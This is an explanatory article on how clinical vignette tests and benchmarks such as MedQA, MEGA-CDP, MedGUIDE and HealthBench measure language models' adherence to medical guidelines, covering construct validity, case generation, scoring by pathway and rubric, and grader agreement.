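# Clinical vignette testing of language models against medical guidelines: what it measures and where it misleads

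## What is a clinical vignette test, and what can its score show?

A clinical vignette test measures how well a doctor or a piece of software decides what to do for hypothetical patients described in short written cases, called vignettes. Each vignette ends in a clinical question, and a grader compares the answer with a reference answer that the test's makers fixed beforehand. In tests of large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, the reference answer often comes from a clinical practice guideline. The score is then the model's adherence, meaning the share of its answers that match the guideline by the study's own definition of a match.

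Vignettes cost little, present every test-taker with the same patient, and harm nobody when the answer is wrong. They can also test care for illnesses that are hard to observe in practice. *Validation of a New Method for Testing Provider Clinical Quality* reports that researchers in Tanzania used them to assess tuberculosis care because too few tuberculosis patients came to the clinics to observe. It is harder to determine what a good score shows, and researchers faced this problem with human doctors well before they tested language models.

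### Guidelines and their recommendations

In a clinical practice guideline, an expert body reviews the evidence on a condition, weighs the benefits and harms of possible actions, and recommends how to diagnose or treat the condition. *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence* (Tan, Dai and colleagues, 2026) splits 3,418 guidelines into 32,155 recommendations and records each one's clinical context, action, goal, strength and level of evidence. The context usually includes both a population, such as young children, and a condition they must meet, such as having diarrhea without signs of dehydration.

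Many guideline panels use the GRADE framework to rate the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of its evidence. Strength is how sure the panel is that the action does more good than harm for the people it covers. A strong recommendation is meant for nearly all of them, while a weak or conditional one depends on the patient's circumstances and wishes. Certainty is how much the panel trusts the underlying studies. A panel may make a strong recommendation on low-certainty evidence when patients would otherwise probably die, or a weak one on excellent evidence when reasonable patients would make different choices. A grader who marks answers only as matching or not matching the guideline ignores both strength and certainty.

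*The Know-Do Gap in Quality of Health Care* (Mohanan, Vera-Hernández and colleagues, 2015) describes a vignette used in rural India, in which a practitioner must decide how to treat a two-year-old boy whose father says he has had loose stools for two days. If the boy shows no signs of dehydration, World Health Organization guidance from 2005 supports oral rehydration salts (a cheap mixture of sugar and salts dissolved in water), with or without zinc, and no unnecessary drugs. The organization's 2013 recommendations include both the salts and zinc, so an answer that leaves out zinc is correct under the 2005 guidance but incomplete under the 2013 recommendations.

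Small changes to the boy's story would change the right answer. Blood in his stools, for example, would point to dysentery. In a companion case about a child with a cough, rapid breathing indicates pneumonia and calls for an antibiotic, but signs of respiratory distress make the pneumonia severe, and the child needs both an antibiotic and urgent referral to a hospital. Guidelines branch because the balance of benefit and harm depends on the severity of the illness and the patient's other conditions. Metformin, a standard drug for type 2 diabetes, is unsafe in advanced kidney disease. Earlier treatment also matters, because a patient whose asthma is getting worse despite an inhaled steroid needs a different next step from one who has never tried it. A decision pathway is the ordered series of checks that leads from a patient's facts to an action, and the author of a vignette has to supply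 enough facts to lead to only one action.

### Vignettes as a measure of doctors

*Comparison of vignettes, standardized patients, and chart abstraction* (Peabody and colleagues, 2000), the best-known validation of the method, predates language models by two decades. The researchers wanted an inexpensive way to measure the quality of outpatient care. Their benchmark was the standardized patient, a trained actor who visits a clinic unannounced, presents a scripted illness and afterwards reports what the doctor did. In 1997 they randomly selected 20 physicians from those who had consented at two US Veterans Affairs medical centers, and used eight cases covering four common conditions. They scored each physician on each case separately from the actor's report, the medical record of that visit, and the physician's answers to a vignette that matched the actor's script. All three scores used the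 same criteria, which came from national guidelines and local expert panels.

Each method produced 160 scores. On average, the physicians met 76.2% of the criteria according to the actors, 71.0% according to the vignettes and 65.6% according to the records. The vignette average was 5.2 percentage points below the actors' figure, which served as the benchmark, and the records average was 10.6 points below it. The order was the same for each of the four conditions, at both sites and at every level of training. UCSF (2004) described a later study of 116 physicians at four sites that also found vignettes more accurate than records. Peabody and colleagues proposed the method for groups of physicians. That restriction matters because a group's average can be close to the benchmark even when some individual doctors' scores are far too high and others' far too low.

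In India, China and Tanzania, however, researchers found practitioners who described correct care in a vignette but did not deliver it in practice, a pattern now known as the know-do gap. *Use of standardised patients for healthcare quality research* traces the name to work by Das and colleagues. In the typical design, an actor posing as a patient visits a practitioner, and a survey team presents the same case on paper some weeks later. *Lessons on the quality of tuberculosis diagnosis from standardized patients* reports that, for a patient with symptoms of tuberculosis, the use of chest X-rays or sputum tests was higher in the vignettes than with the actors, by 47 percentage points in China and 62 in Delhi.

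Mohanan and colleagues tested 340 practitioners in the Indian state of Bihar, 80% of whom had no formal medical degree. In the vignette about the boy with diarrhea, 20.9% prescribed potentially harmful treatments, but 71.9% did so when an actor played the father. Only 3.5% gave the fully correct treatment in the vignette, and none gave it to the actor. For pneumonia, however, more practitioners prescribed correctly for the actor (13.0%) than in the vignette (8.8%). Lack of knowledge accounted for much of the poor treatment in Bihar.

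A larger experiment, *Investigating the know-do gap in antibiotics prescribing* (Wagner, Mohanan and colleagues, 2025), separates knowledge from conduct more cleanly. It tested private providers in two Indian states on a case of viral diarrhea in a child, which antibiotics do not treat. Half of the 2,282 providers said in the vignette that they would prescribe antibiotics, according to CIDRAP's *Study highlights gaps between antibiotic knowledge, appropriate prescribing*. Of those who answered correctly, 62% still prescribed antibiotics to an actor who described the same child. Wagner and colleagues estimated that prescribing would fall by 6 percentage points if every provider had perfect knowledge, and by 30 points if providers acted on what they already knew.

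Their randomized experiments traced the gap to providers' belief that parents want antibiotics. When the actor expressed a preference for rehydration salts, inappropriate antibiotic use fell by 17 percentage points on average, Duke University reported, while removing the profit from drug sales made no meaningful difference. A language model earns nothing from a prescription and has no patients to retain, so there is no reason to expect it to fail in quite this way. But Peabody's physicians did somewhat more for the actors than their vignette answers suggested, and the Indian providers did far worse than theirs suggested. How closely written answers track care therefore depends on who is being tested and where, and it has to be checked for each new kind of test-taker, including language models.

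### From symptom checkers to licensing exams

*Evaluation of symptom checkers for self diagnosis and triage* (Semigran, Linder and colleagues, 2015) was the first systematic study of how accurate online symptom checkers are. It covered 23 free tools that suggest a diagnosis, or advise how urgently to seek care, from the symptoms a user enters. The researchers tested the tools on 45 vignettes: 15 emergencies, 15 cases for an ordinary appointment and 15 that people could safely manage at home. The tools listed the right diagnosis first in 34% of evaluations and gave appropriate advice on urgency in 57%. The urgency figure was 80% for emergencies, 55% for the middle group and 33% for self-care. Most errors in urgency advice were on the cautious side, but any error on an emergency was under-triage, meaning advice to seek less urgent care than the reference answer requires.

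Kopka and Feufel (2026) note in *How to Evaluate the Accuracy of Symptom Checkers* that most later studies copied the audit's procedure, sometimes with more cases or with language models among the tools, and inherited its weaknesses. The audit's cases came largely from teaching materials and describe unambiguous illness. Two physicians supplied the reference answers, so the audit measured agreement with clinical judgment rather than with a guideline. The cases were also split equally between three levels of urgency, which does not match the mix among people who use these tools. If, hypothetically, a tenth of users had emergencies, three tenths needed an appointment and six tenths could stay at home, the same tools with the same success rates at each level would score about 44% instead of 57%.

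Researchers later gave the same 45 cases to an early version of ChatGPT. The appendix to *Computer-assisted diagnosis* prints each vignette beside a version rewritten in the voice of a patient or relative, without the laboratory and imaging results. In the heart attack case, the original includes an electrocardiogram with the classic signs of a blocked artery, while the rewritten version mentions only pain, sweating and breathlessness. The rewritten vignettes are closer to what a patient would type, but they make it a different test from the original. The researchers acknowledged that other clinicians might disagree with their scoring.

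Medical licensing exams provided many more cases, along with answer keys. The most widely used set is MedQA, drawn from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. Its English-language test set has 1,273 items, each typically a vignette followed by a question and four answer choices. *Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (Alaa, Hartvigsen and colleagues, 2025) surveyed the 100 most cited papers on medical language models from the preceding five years and found that 60% relied on public question sets built from exams, most often MedQA.

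Leading models score close to the maximum on this test. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (Freyer, Glauert and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language model configurations (each a model together with its settings) on all 1,273 questions in October 2026. Without search or reference texts, they scored between 78.32% and 96.86%. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested fourteen models, which all exceeded the human pass mark of 60%, with a top score of 94.7%.

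Exam vignettes are less demanding than the interviews in Bihar, where practitioners had to draw the facts out of the interviewer and 86.8% never asked whether the boy had blood in his stools. An exam question supplies such a fact if the answer depends on it. The four answer choices also help. When Nananukul and Kejriwal withheld them, mean accuracy across three exam sets fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of that drop may reflect questions that have no single right answer without the options, but the drop is too large to ignore. MedQA also leans toward diagnosis, as Alaa and colleagues found, whereas many guideline recommendations concern treatment.

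### Four claims that a score might support

If a model does well on a set of guideline vignettes that includes the boy with diarrhea, readers might draw four conclusions, each stronger than the last. The first is that the model can recall the guideline, so that it names the salts and the zinc when asked what the World Health Organization recommends for a child with diarrhea and no dehydration. The second is that it can apply the guideline to a described patient, which means working out from the father's account that this recommendation is the relevant one and leaving out the antibiotic. The third is that it will do so in a clinic, where the father may not mention the blood, the record may be forty pages long and a nurse may override the advice. The fourth is that patients will benefit, in this case that fewer children will become dangerously dehydrated.

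Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced the idea in psychology in 1955 for traits that can't be measured directly, such as depression. Samuel Messick later argued that validity belongs to the interpretation of a score and not to the test itself. On that view, it makes little sense to ask whether a vignette test is valid without saying which of the four claims its score is meant to support, because a score of 90% can be good evidence of recall but poor evidence of performance in a clinic. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 articles that introduced tests for language models and found that only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity.

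Each step up the ladder needs evidence of its own. Recall does not guarantee application, and Tan and colleagues measured a wide gap between the two in models released up to August 2025. For the step from exam questions toward the clinic, Alaa and colleagues devised a direct check. They matched each MedQA question with ten notes from a hospital's records in which the correct answer, a drug or a diagnosis, appeared in the physician's plan. They then calculated

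α = P(correct on the real case | correct on the MedQA question),

the probability that a model gets a real case right given that it got the matching exam question right. If exam success guaranteed success on real cases, α would be 1. If exam success carried no information, α would equal the model's ordinary accuracy on the real cases. GPT-4 scored 71% on the exam questions and 28% on the hospital cases, with an α of 0.29. Llama 3, an open model from Meta, scored 54% and 48%, with an α of 0.56. For GPT-4, then, knowing that it had answered the exam question correctly told the researchers almost nothing about the real patient.

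Those models are now old, GPT-4 often gave no answer on the hospital notes, and two patients who share a diagnosis may have little else in common, so the figures should not be applied to current systems. The procedure will stay useful for longer, because a hospital can use it to test the third claim on its own records. Having a model read old notes still differs from using it with staff and patients, however.

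The fourth claim has the least evidence, but there is a precedent among human doctors. *Methods to improve quality performance at scale in lower- and middle-income countries* describes a randomized study in the Philippines in which doctors who did better on a demanding set of vignettes improved their care, and their patients' health improved with it. The researchers had to measure the patients' health to establish this, because vignette scores alone could not show it. Kopka and Feufel likewise recommend that software be tested on vignettes first, as a preclinical stage to pick out promising tools, then in studies with real users and, if those succeed, in clinical trials.

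## How is a clinical guideline turned into test cases?

Expert panels write guidelines for clinicians to read, so a researcher who wants thousands of test cases first has to turn the text into explicit decisions. MEGA-CDP, a test set from August 2026, illustrates the whole procedure well because the researchers used a language model for nearly all of it and published the instructions they gave the model. In *Benchmarking Clinical Decision Pathway Adherence in Large Language Models*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) describe converting 2,274 English and Chinese guidelines into 42,353 patient cases, each with a correct conclusion and the steps that lead to it.

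### From guideline to decision tree

Chen and colleagues collected guidelines from 2020 to 2025, left out those that consist mainly of flowcharts, and converted the rest from PDF to plain text. They then used GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, to rewrite each guideline as a decision tree. Each branching point is a yes-or-no question about the patient, and each endpoint, or leaf, is a conclusion such as a diagnosis or treatment.

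The researchers told GPT-5.2 to write questions that each cover one finding a clinician can observe or measure. "Does the patient have pneumonia?" would break this rule, because pneumonia is the conclusion the questions are supposed to establish. The questions had to cover the signs that define pneumonia in the guideline, such as rapid breathing. The model also had to use only medical knowledge from the guideline and quote the sentences that support each question and each leaf.

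Each route from the first question to a leaf is one decision pathway. The guidelines yielded an average of about 19 pathways each. The median pathway has six questions, and the longest has 62.

A small, made-up decision tree for a child with diarrhea shows how a pathway becomes a patient vignette. The tree is much simpler than the real guidance.

1. Is there blood in the stools? If yes, treat the child for dysentery. If no, go to question 2.
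2. Does the child show signs of dehydration? If yes, treat the dehydration under supervision. If no, go to question 3.
3. Have the loose stools lasted 14 days or more? If yes, treat the child for persistent diarrhea. If no, give rehydration salts and zinc at home, without an antibiotic.

Three questions in a row give this tree four pathways, and each pathway becomes one test case. If every answer is no, the child goes home with salts and zinc.

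GPT-5.2 wrote the vignettes too. For each pathway, it had to affirm or deny every finding as the pathway requires, replace any numerical range with a specific and plausible number, and hide the structure of the tree. It also had to end by naming the purpose of the decision, such as diagnosis or management, and it could add no other information. Under these rules, the vignette for the last pathway might read:

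> A child presented to the clinic after two days of loose stools without blood. Examination found no signs of dehydration. The main clinical question was how to manage the illness.

"Two days" represents "less than 14 days". The vignette omits the child's age and weight because none of the three questions depends on them. Changing the duration of the stools to 20 days would lead to a different leaf. A set that covers every pathway therefore tests both sides of each branching point, which is hard to do when writing cases one by one.

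### Errors in the conversion

Chen and colleagues used a language model and human reviewers to check a sample of the results. Among the cases from 500 guidelines, they found problems in fewer than 0.5% of the pathways and fewer than 1% of the vignettes. But the check mainly compared the tree, the pathway and the vignette with one another. If GPT-5.2 misread a guideline when it built the tree, the pathway and the vignette would contain the same mistake and still agree with the tree.

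Deng, Martin and colleagues (2026) also found such mistakes in *CPGPrompt*. They had a language model convert guidelines on headache, lower back pain and prostate cancer into decision trees, then checked the trees by hand. The model sometimes miscounted how many criteria a patient must meet, as when a diagnosis requires two features out of three. It also handled time limits, such as symptoms lasting more than a certain number of weeks, less precisely than the symptoms themselves.

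*Guideline2Graph* (Kilic, Gurbuz and colleagues, 2026) compared automatic conversions of a prostate guideline with a reference version. With existing methods, only 19.6% of the links produced between steps were correct, and only 16.1% of the links in the reference were captured. The paper's own method, which splits a long guideline into sections, converts each one and merges the results, raised these figures to 69.0% and 87.5%. These results come from a single guideline, and Chen and colleagues selected documents that should be easier to convert, so they are not an estimate of MEGA-CDP's error rate. They are still a good reason to have clinicians compare the trees with the original guidelines before relying on the answers.

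### Scoring the steps as well as the conclusion

In the simpler version of the test, the model receives the full guideline and a vignette and must write out its steps and conclusion. The steps are difficult to compare with the reference because the model may word them differently, leave some out or change their order. Chen and colleagues therefore devised the pathway consistency cost (PCC), a measure for which lower values are better.

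A model judge, which is a language model that grades another model's output, first compares every reference step with every step the tested model wrote. It rates how well they match from 1 to 5. The researchers average five such ratings and rescale the result to a similarity between 0 and 1. The distance between two steps is then

D = 1 − similarity.

Next, an algorithm called dynamic time warping pairs up the two lists of steps. It must pair the first step with the first and the last with the last, and it must move forward through both lists without going back or leaving any step unpaired. One step may be paired with several steps in the other list, which allows for lists of different lengths. Among all the pairings that obey these rules, the algorithm picks the one with the smallest total distance. If that pairing has K pairs, then

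PCC = (D₁ + D₂ + … + D_K) / K.

Suppose a model sends the child home with salts and zinc, which is correct, but mentions only the absence of blood and the short duration. The reference has three steps and the model has two, with these distances between them:

| Reference step | Model's step 1: no blood | Model's step 2: less than 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No blood | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2. No dehydration | 0.6 | 0.7 |
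| 3. Less than 14 days | 0.9 | 0.2 |

The pairing has to start at 0.1 and end at 0.2. The dehydration step matches neither of the model's steps well, but it has to be paired with one of them. Pairing it with the first gives a total of 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.9, and pairing it with the second gives 1.0. Pairings that use four cells of the table total at least 1.6. The lowest total is therefore 0.9 over three pairs, so the PCC is 0.30, or 30%.

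The formula gives every pair the same weight. The missing step in this example is the check for the most immediate danger to the child, but leaving out a trivial step at the same distance would lower the score just as much. PCC also falls when steps are reordered, even where the order has no medical importance, so a clinician who looked for dehydration before asking about blood would score lower.

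To check the measure, two people compared 200 pairs of model-written pathways and chose the one in each pair closer to the reference. PCC matched their choices 90% of the time, as often as the two people agreed with each other. However, its absolute value depends heavily on the judge. GPT-5.4 had an average PCC of 28.4% with GPT-5.4 Mini as the judge, 18.5% with the small open model Qwen3-8B, and 62.9% with BERTScore, an automatic measure of text similarity. It ranked first of 16 models each time. So PCC can help compare models, but a value of 28% means little by itself.

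### What the first results show

Chen and colleagues tested the 16 models on 7,458 cases from 440 of the guidelines. They also ran a harder version, in which the model has the guideline but no vignette and must ask the patient for the facts, one yes-or-no question at a time. Another language model plays the patient. Five of the models show the range of results, all in percent:

| Model | Correct outcomes, full vignette | PCC, full vignette | Correct outcomes, asking for facts | PCC, asking for facts |
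|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 75.8 | 41.2 | 26.6 | 63.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.4 | 32.4 | 45.4 | 55.9 |
| Baichuan-M3-235B | 66.7 | 42.4 | 35.1 | 68.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 65.1 | 44.6 | 28.7 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 63.1 | 28.4 | 23.7 | 67.4 |

OpenAI and Anthropic have released stronger models since, so the pattern of results matters more than the absolute scores. A language model also graded the outcomes from 1 to 5. Chen and colleagues do not explain how they converted these grades into percentages, so the percentages may include partial credit.

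GPT-5.4 had the best PCC with a full vignette but came eleventh on outcomes. One late mistake can produce this combination. If a model gets the first five steps of a six-step pathway nearly right, at a distance of 0.1 each, but misreads the last one, at a distance of 0.9, its PCC is 1.4 / 6, or about 23%. That is better than GPT-5.4's average, but the patient gets the wrong treatment. Shared phrasing may also have helped GPT-5.4, since an earlier model from the same family wrote the reference cases.

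A model can also reach the correct decision without following the guideline. Chen and colleagues print an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so after leaving out some of the guideline's checks, reversing others and adding unnecessary ones. The model in the diarrhea example got the right answer without considering dehydration because the child was not dehydrated. If it skipped the same check with a dehydrated child, it could send that child home. A score based on outcomes alone would reveal the problem only if the test also included a dehydrated child and the model got that case wrong. Still, the outcome matters more to a patient than the steps that led to it, so PCC is useful alongside an outcome score but a poor replacement for it.

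All 16 models did worse when they had to ask for the facts. The share of correct outcomes fell by 40.5 percentage points on average. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the best model in this version, it fell from 75.4% to 45.4%. Baichuan-M3, a medical model trained from Qwen3-235B, did better than Qwen3-235B at asking for facts but worse when it had the full vignette.

Part of the drop may come from the test's design. The simulated patient can answer only yes or no, and it makes up an answer when the vignette doesn't contain one. If a model asks about a fever that the vignette never mentions, an invented "yes" could lead it to a different leaf even if it follows the guideline correctly. Some models also did not keep to the required format. GPT-5.4 completed only 74.8% of its conversations. Even if every incomplete conversation was counted as wrong, the model would have been right in just 32% of those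 it finished.

In a later experiment with the same cases, Lu, Guo and colleagues (2026, *More Reasoning Is Not Always Better*) had Qwen3-8B extract the facts that the tree needs from each vignette. An ordinary program with fixed rules then followed the tree, and the model wrote up the answer. Agreement with the reference conclusion was 96.3%, compared with 83.2% when the model did everything itself with the same guideline knowledge. (Chen and colleagues reported 60.9% for this model under their own setup, so figures from the two papers are not comparable.) Qwen3-8B evidently understood most of the vignettes and made many of its errors while following the rules. The high score of the fixed rules also suggests that each vignette supplies the facts for one pathway through an explicit tree, as its makers intended. Success on these vignettes is evidence that a model can follow written rules, but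 much weaker evidence of judgment in unclear cases.

### Cases written by experts and cases from flowcharts

AMEGA, an older test of guideline adherence, has 20 patient cases with six to eight questions each, 135 in total, according to *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking* (Vladika, Domres and colleagues, 2026). The answers are free text and are graded against 1,337 criteria, about ten per question. Tan and colleagues count AMEGA among the tests that depend on questions curated by experts. With several questions per case, the test can examine multiple decisions about the same patient in depth, but 20 patients are few, even with so many grading criteria.

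Expert time limits the size of such tests. For *CancerGUIDE* (2025), 13 oncologists spent more than 130 hours annotating the guideline pathways of 121 patients with lung cancer. At that rate, the 42,353 cases in MEGA-CDP would take about 45,000 hours to annotate, and some of the work would have to be redone whenever a guideline changed.

*MedGUIDE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) starts with decision trees that experts had already drawn for the guidelines of the National Comprehensive Cancer Network, an alliance of US cancer centers. Two medical experts selected trees for 17 common cancers, and the team dropped any with loops or ambiguous endpoints, which left 55 trees. GPT-4o listed the pathways through them, and people reviewed the results. Starting from existing trees avoids the riskiest step in MEGA-CDP, where a model has to extract the tree from ordinary prose.

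Fourteen language models then wrote patient profiles for the pathways, which made the wording more varied than if one model had written them all. Each profile became a multiple-choice question about the next step in care. The options were all the leaves of the same tree, so the wrong answers are real recommendations for other patients with the same disease. GPT-4.1 did best of the 25 models tested in 2025, answering 64.4% of questions correctly without seeing the tree. The test scores only the final choice, so a lucky guess counts as much as an answer reached through the correct pathway.

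Li and colleagues began with 16,000 generated questions, scored them for clinical and general quality, and kept the best 7,747, fewer than half. Six annotators rated the clinical quality of 500 questions, and a model trained on those ratings scored the other 15,500. Li and colleagues call the annotators medical experts but list them as one medical student and five people from biology, bioengineering and population health.

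The sample question in the paper is obviously flawed because it includes the answer. It describes a man whose leukemia returned and then responded to treatment, says the plan is to give him six cycles of arsenic trioxide as consolidation therapy, and then asks which consolidation therapy he should have. A model could choose the correct option, arsenic trioxide, by matching words, without knowing the guideline. One flawed question is weak evidence about the thousands of others, although the researchers chose this one as their example.

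Tan and colleagues had a model write one conversation for each recommendation they had extracted, without using decision trees. A review involving 56 clinicians found more than 99% of the conversations suitable for the test. This method can include a recommendation that stands alone in a guideline, but it doesn't test whether a model can work through a series of dependent decisions.

Generated cases are the only practical way to cover thousands of recommendations, and researchers can replace them quickly when the guidance changes. But their number can give a false sense of precision. The four children in the diarrhea example share most of their facts, and a mistake in the first question of the tree could make all four answers wrong. Expert-written cases are better suited to difficult patients, if the experts choose such patients. A sensible test would use generated cases to find the branches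 where a model fails, and a smaller set from clinicians to see how it handles patients who don't fit neatly into a tree.

### What the conversion leaves out

A generated vignette contains every fact that its pathway needs and little else, so the model being tested doesn't have to work out which facts are relevant. Real parents may not know whether there was blood in the stools, and they may talk at length about a rash unrelated to the diarrhea. Deng and colleagues told the model that wrote their headache cases to leave out unrelated symptoms and anything that might suggest another kind of headache. The example prompt also required the note to state that the patient had the condition.

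Lu and colleagues also tested their method on LungCURE, a set of 1,000 real lung cancer cases with the plans that the treating clinicians wrote. Using Qwen3-8B, the system that had agreed with 96.3% of the MEGA-CDP conclusions scored only about 55% for agreement with the clinicians' plans. The two scores use different measures, and a clinician may have good reasons to depart from a guideline. But the system also identified the exact stage of the cancer in only about 31% of the cases. The choice of treatment depends on the stage, and a vignette would have stated the facts needed to work it out.

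Expert-written questions can also be tidier than real cases. Vladika and colleagues built a system that checks each statement in a model's answer against guideline text. It found nothing to correct in 88.3% of the answers to 60 questions written by a medical expert, but in only 20% of the answers about 40 real patients from a hospital's tumor board, a meeting where specialists discuss difficult cancer cases.

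Trees also work poorly for patients who have two problems at once. In the diarrhea example, a child with both bloody stools and dehydration would be assigned treatment for dysentery at the first question and never be checked for dehydration. A more carefully designed tree could handle this combination, but each additional condition multiplies the number of branches. Li and colleagues excluded cancer trees with loops or ambiguous endpoints, which removed some of the places where real treatment goes back a step or the guideline leaves room for choice.

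Some recommendations never become test cases. *MedGuideX* (2026), which turns guidelines into executable code, discards any recommendation that can't be expressed as a condition followed by a concrete action. Advice to discuss a drug's benefits and side effects with the patient is hard to express in this form, although it may be what a panel intends by a weak recommendation. Chen and colleagues did not ask GPT-5.2 to record the strength of recommendations, so the trees also lose the distinction between strong and weak ones.

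A case written from a guideline pathway usually has an answer in the guideline, but doctors also see patients whom the guideline doesn't cover. Deng and colleagues wrote some cases that met none of the criteria for referral to a specialist, to see whether their system would refer people unnecessarily. These made up 30 of the 128 headache cases and five of the 96 prostate cases. All 99 back pain cases needed a referral, so a program that referred everyone would have had a perfect score on that set.

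## Who decides whether an answer follows the guideline?

Once a vignette has a reference answer, a grader can compare the model's answer with it in four main ways. If the reference is a letter or a plain yes or no, the comparison is almost mechanical. *Process-Oriented, Behaviorally Anchored Assessment of Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* reports that multiple-choice and short-answer accuracy still dominate the field. A physician can also rate a free-text answer as a whole. Alternatively, graders can use a rubric, which lists criteria worth a number of points each, or a severity scale, which rates how much harm the answer could do, from acceptable to dangerous. These methods can rank the same answers differently, so a model's measured adherence depends partly on which one the researchers chose.

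### A rubric and a severity scale applied to the same answers

For the two-year-old with diarrhea and no dehydration, an invented rubric might give up to 23 points: 8 for recommending rehydration salts, 5 for zinc, 4 for advice to keep feeding the child and 6 for naming the signs that should bring the father back, such as blood in the stools. It might subtract 8 points for recommending loperamide, a drug that slows the bowel and can seriously harm small children.

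| | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Salts, zinc, feeding, warning signs, loperamide | Salts only |
| Points | 8 + 5 + 4 + 6 − 8 = 15 | 8 |
| Rubric score | 65% | 35% |
| Severity scale | Dangerous | Acceptable but incomplete |

Answer A wins easily on the rubric but loses on the severity scale. The rubric adds up points, so four pieces of good advice can outweigh a dangerous one. Raising the penalty to 10 points would still leave A at 57%. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese test, calls this kind of scoring compensatory and uses a threshold instead of a simple sum.

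The severity scale can also mislead. B might get the same rating as an answer that included the zinc, the feeding advice and the warning signs, although a child treated according to the fuller answer would get better care. Researchers can avoid both problems by reporting the rubric score together with a count of dangerous answers.

### HealthBench

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, is the best-known test graded by rubric. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries helped create its 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, and each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. For example, an answer earns 7 points for stating that antibiotics do not treat viral infections, and loses 8 points for recommending a double dose of the blood thinner warfarin after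 a missed one (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026, *Does the Citation Matter?*).

A model judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, decides whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is then

score = (points of all criteria met, including negative ones) / (total of the positive points).

Agnoli and colleagues used 3,611 of the questions to grade the AI summaries at the top of Google's search results. The rubrics had a median of 12 criteria, and about 30% of all criteria described something to avoid. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. They scored 54.2% on criteria for accuracy but only 21.6% on criteria for completeness, so much of the loss came from omissions, and the overall score does not mean that 62% of their content was wrong. *Cura 1T* (2026), a paper on training a medical model, also found that omissions accounted for most of the points its base model lost. Where a rubric listed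 a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the Google summaries made it.

Scores on HealthBench rose quickly, from 32.0% for GPT-4o to 67.2% for GPT-5 with extended reasoning, according to an OpenAI chart. In November 2026, *InclusionMed* (2026), an open project that selects and reruns medical tests, left HealthBench out of its index because the test did not distinguish well enough between the eight current models the project tried on it.

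The project kept HealthBench Professional, a newer test built around the work of clinicians. OpenAI launched it in April 2026 and claimed that its own model outperformed physicians (Becker's Physician Leadership, *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks*). *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI selected the test's 525 tasks from 15,079 conversations between clinicians and a model. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) counts 1,135 criteria, or about two per task, so a single decision by the judge can greatly change a task's score.

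The InclusionMed researchers ran every task eight times per model. They also used the test's adjustment for length, since a longer answer has more chances to meet a criterion. These are the scores of five leading models on four kinds of task, with the median for the ten models that rank highest in the project's index:

| Model | Assessment and diagnosis | Treatment | Patient communication | Safety and ethics |
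|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.7 | 63.3 | 82.0 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.9 | 58.4 | 69.8 | 58.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 60.8 | 55.5 | 68.4 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 59.4 | 53.8 | 64.4 | 51.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 56.8 | 39.1 | 61.4 | 21.0 |
| Median of ten models | 59.1 | 53.0 | 69.1 | 48.8 |

All ten models did worse on treatment than on diagnosis, and many guideline recommendations are about treatment. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash came within three points of Gemini 4 Argon on diagnosis but was 30 points behind on safety and ethics.

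GPT-6 Astra leads every column. That may reflect better medical judgment, but OpenAI built the test, which could also give its models an advantage. According to *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, 2026), the company uses feedback from its network of more than 260 physicians both to shape how ChatGPT answers health questions and to create rubrics for its tests. A model trained toward these physicians' preferences would do well on rubrics that reflect them, even if physicians elsewhere had different priorities.

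### How well do graders agree?

Researchers usually check a grader by having a second grader mark the same answers. The raw share of matching marks can mislead, because two graders who both mark most criteria "not met" will often match by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance.

Suppose two graders each make 100 judgments. Both choose "met" on 20 and "not met" on 70. They disagree on the other 10, with each grader alone in choosing "met" on five. Their observed agreement is (20 + 70) / 100 = 0.90. Each grader chose "met" 25 times and "not met" 75 times. If they had handed out those marks at random, they would have agreed with a probability of

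0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.625.

Kappa is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the graders achieved:

κ = (0.90 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) = 0.73.

A grader who marked everything "not met" would agree with either of them 75% of the time, but chance agreement would also be 75%, so kappa would be zero. Chance agreement was also high in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), where three language models sorted HealthBench criteria into three types. The models agreed at a rate of 0.80, but chance alone would have produced 0.65, so a version of kappa for more than two graders was only 0.43.

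For HealthBench's judge, OpenAI reported a different measure, macro-F1, which scores "met" and "not met" separately, counting both missed cases and false alarms, and averages the two scores. In the data used to check the judge, physicians marked 77% of the criteria "met", so a judge that marked everything "met" would have high raw agreement but a poor macro-F1. Agnoli and colleagues repeated the check on 3,000 examples. GPT-4.1 scored 0.707 against the physicians, and the physicians scored 0.681 against one another.

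Both figures are far from 1, partly because the physicians often disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas analyzed 60,896 physician judgments on 29,511 cases, each pairing an answer with a criterion, and found a split in 22.5% of them. When two physicians disagree, a judge can match only one. If every case had exactly two physicians, as 94% did, even the best possible judge would match an individual physician at most

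77.5% + 22.5% / 2 = 88.75%

of the time. It could still agree with physicians more often than they agreed with one another, simply by siding with the more common view. A majority vote removes some of these splits, so it is no surprise that *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) found a higher macro-F1 of 0.930 when it compared its automated grader with the majority of three physicians.

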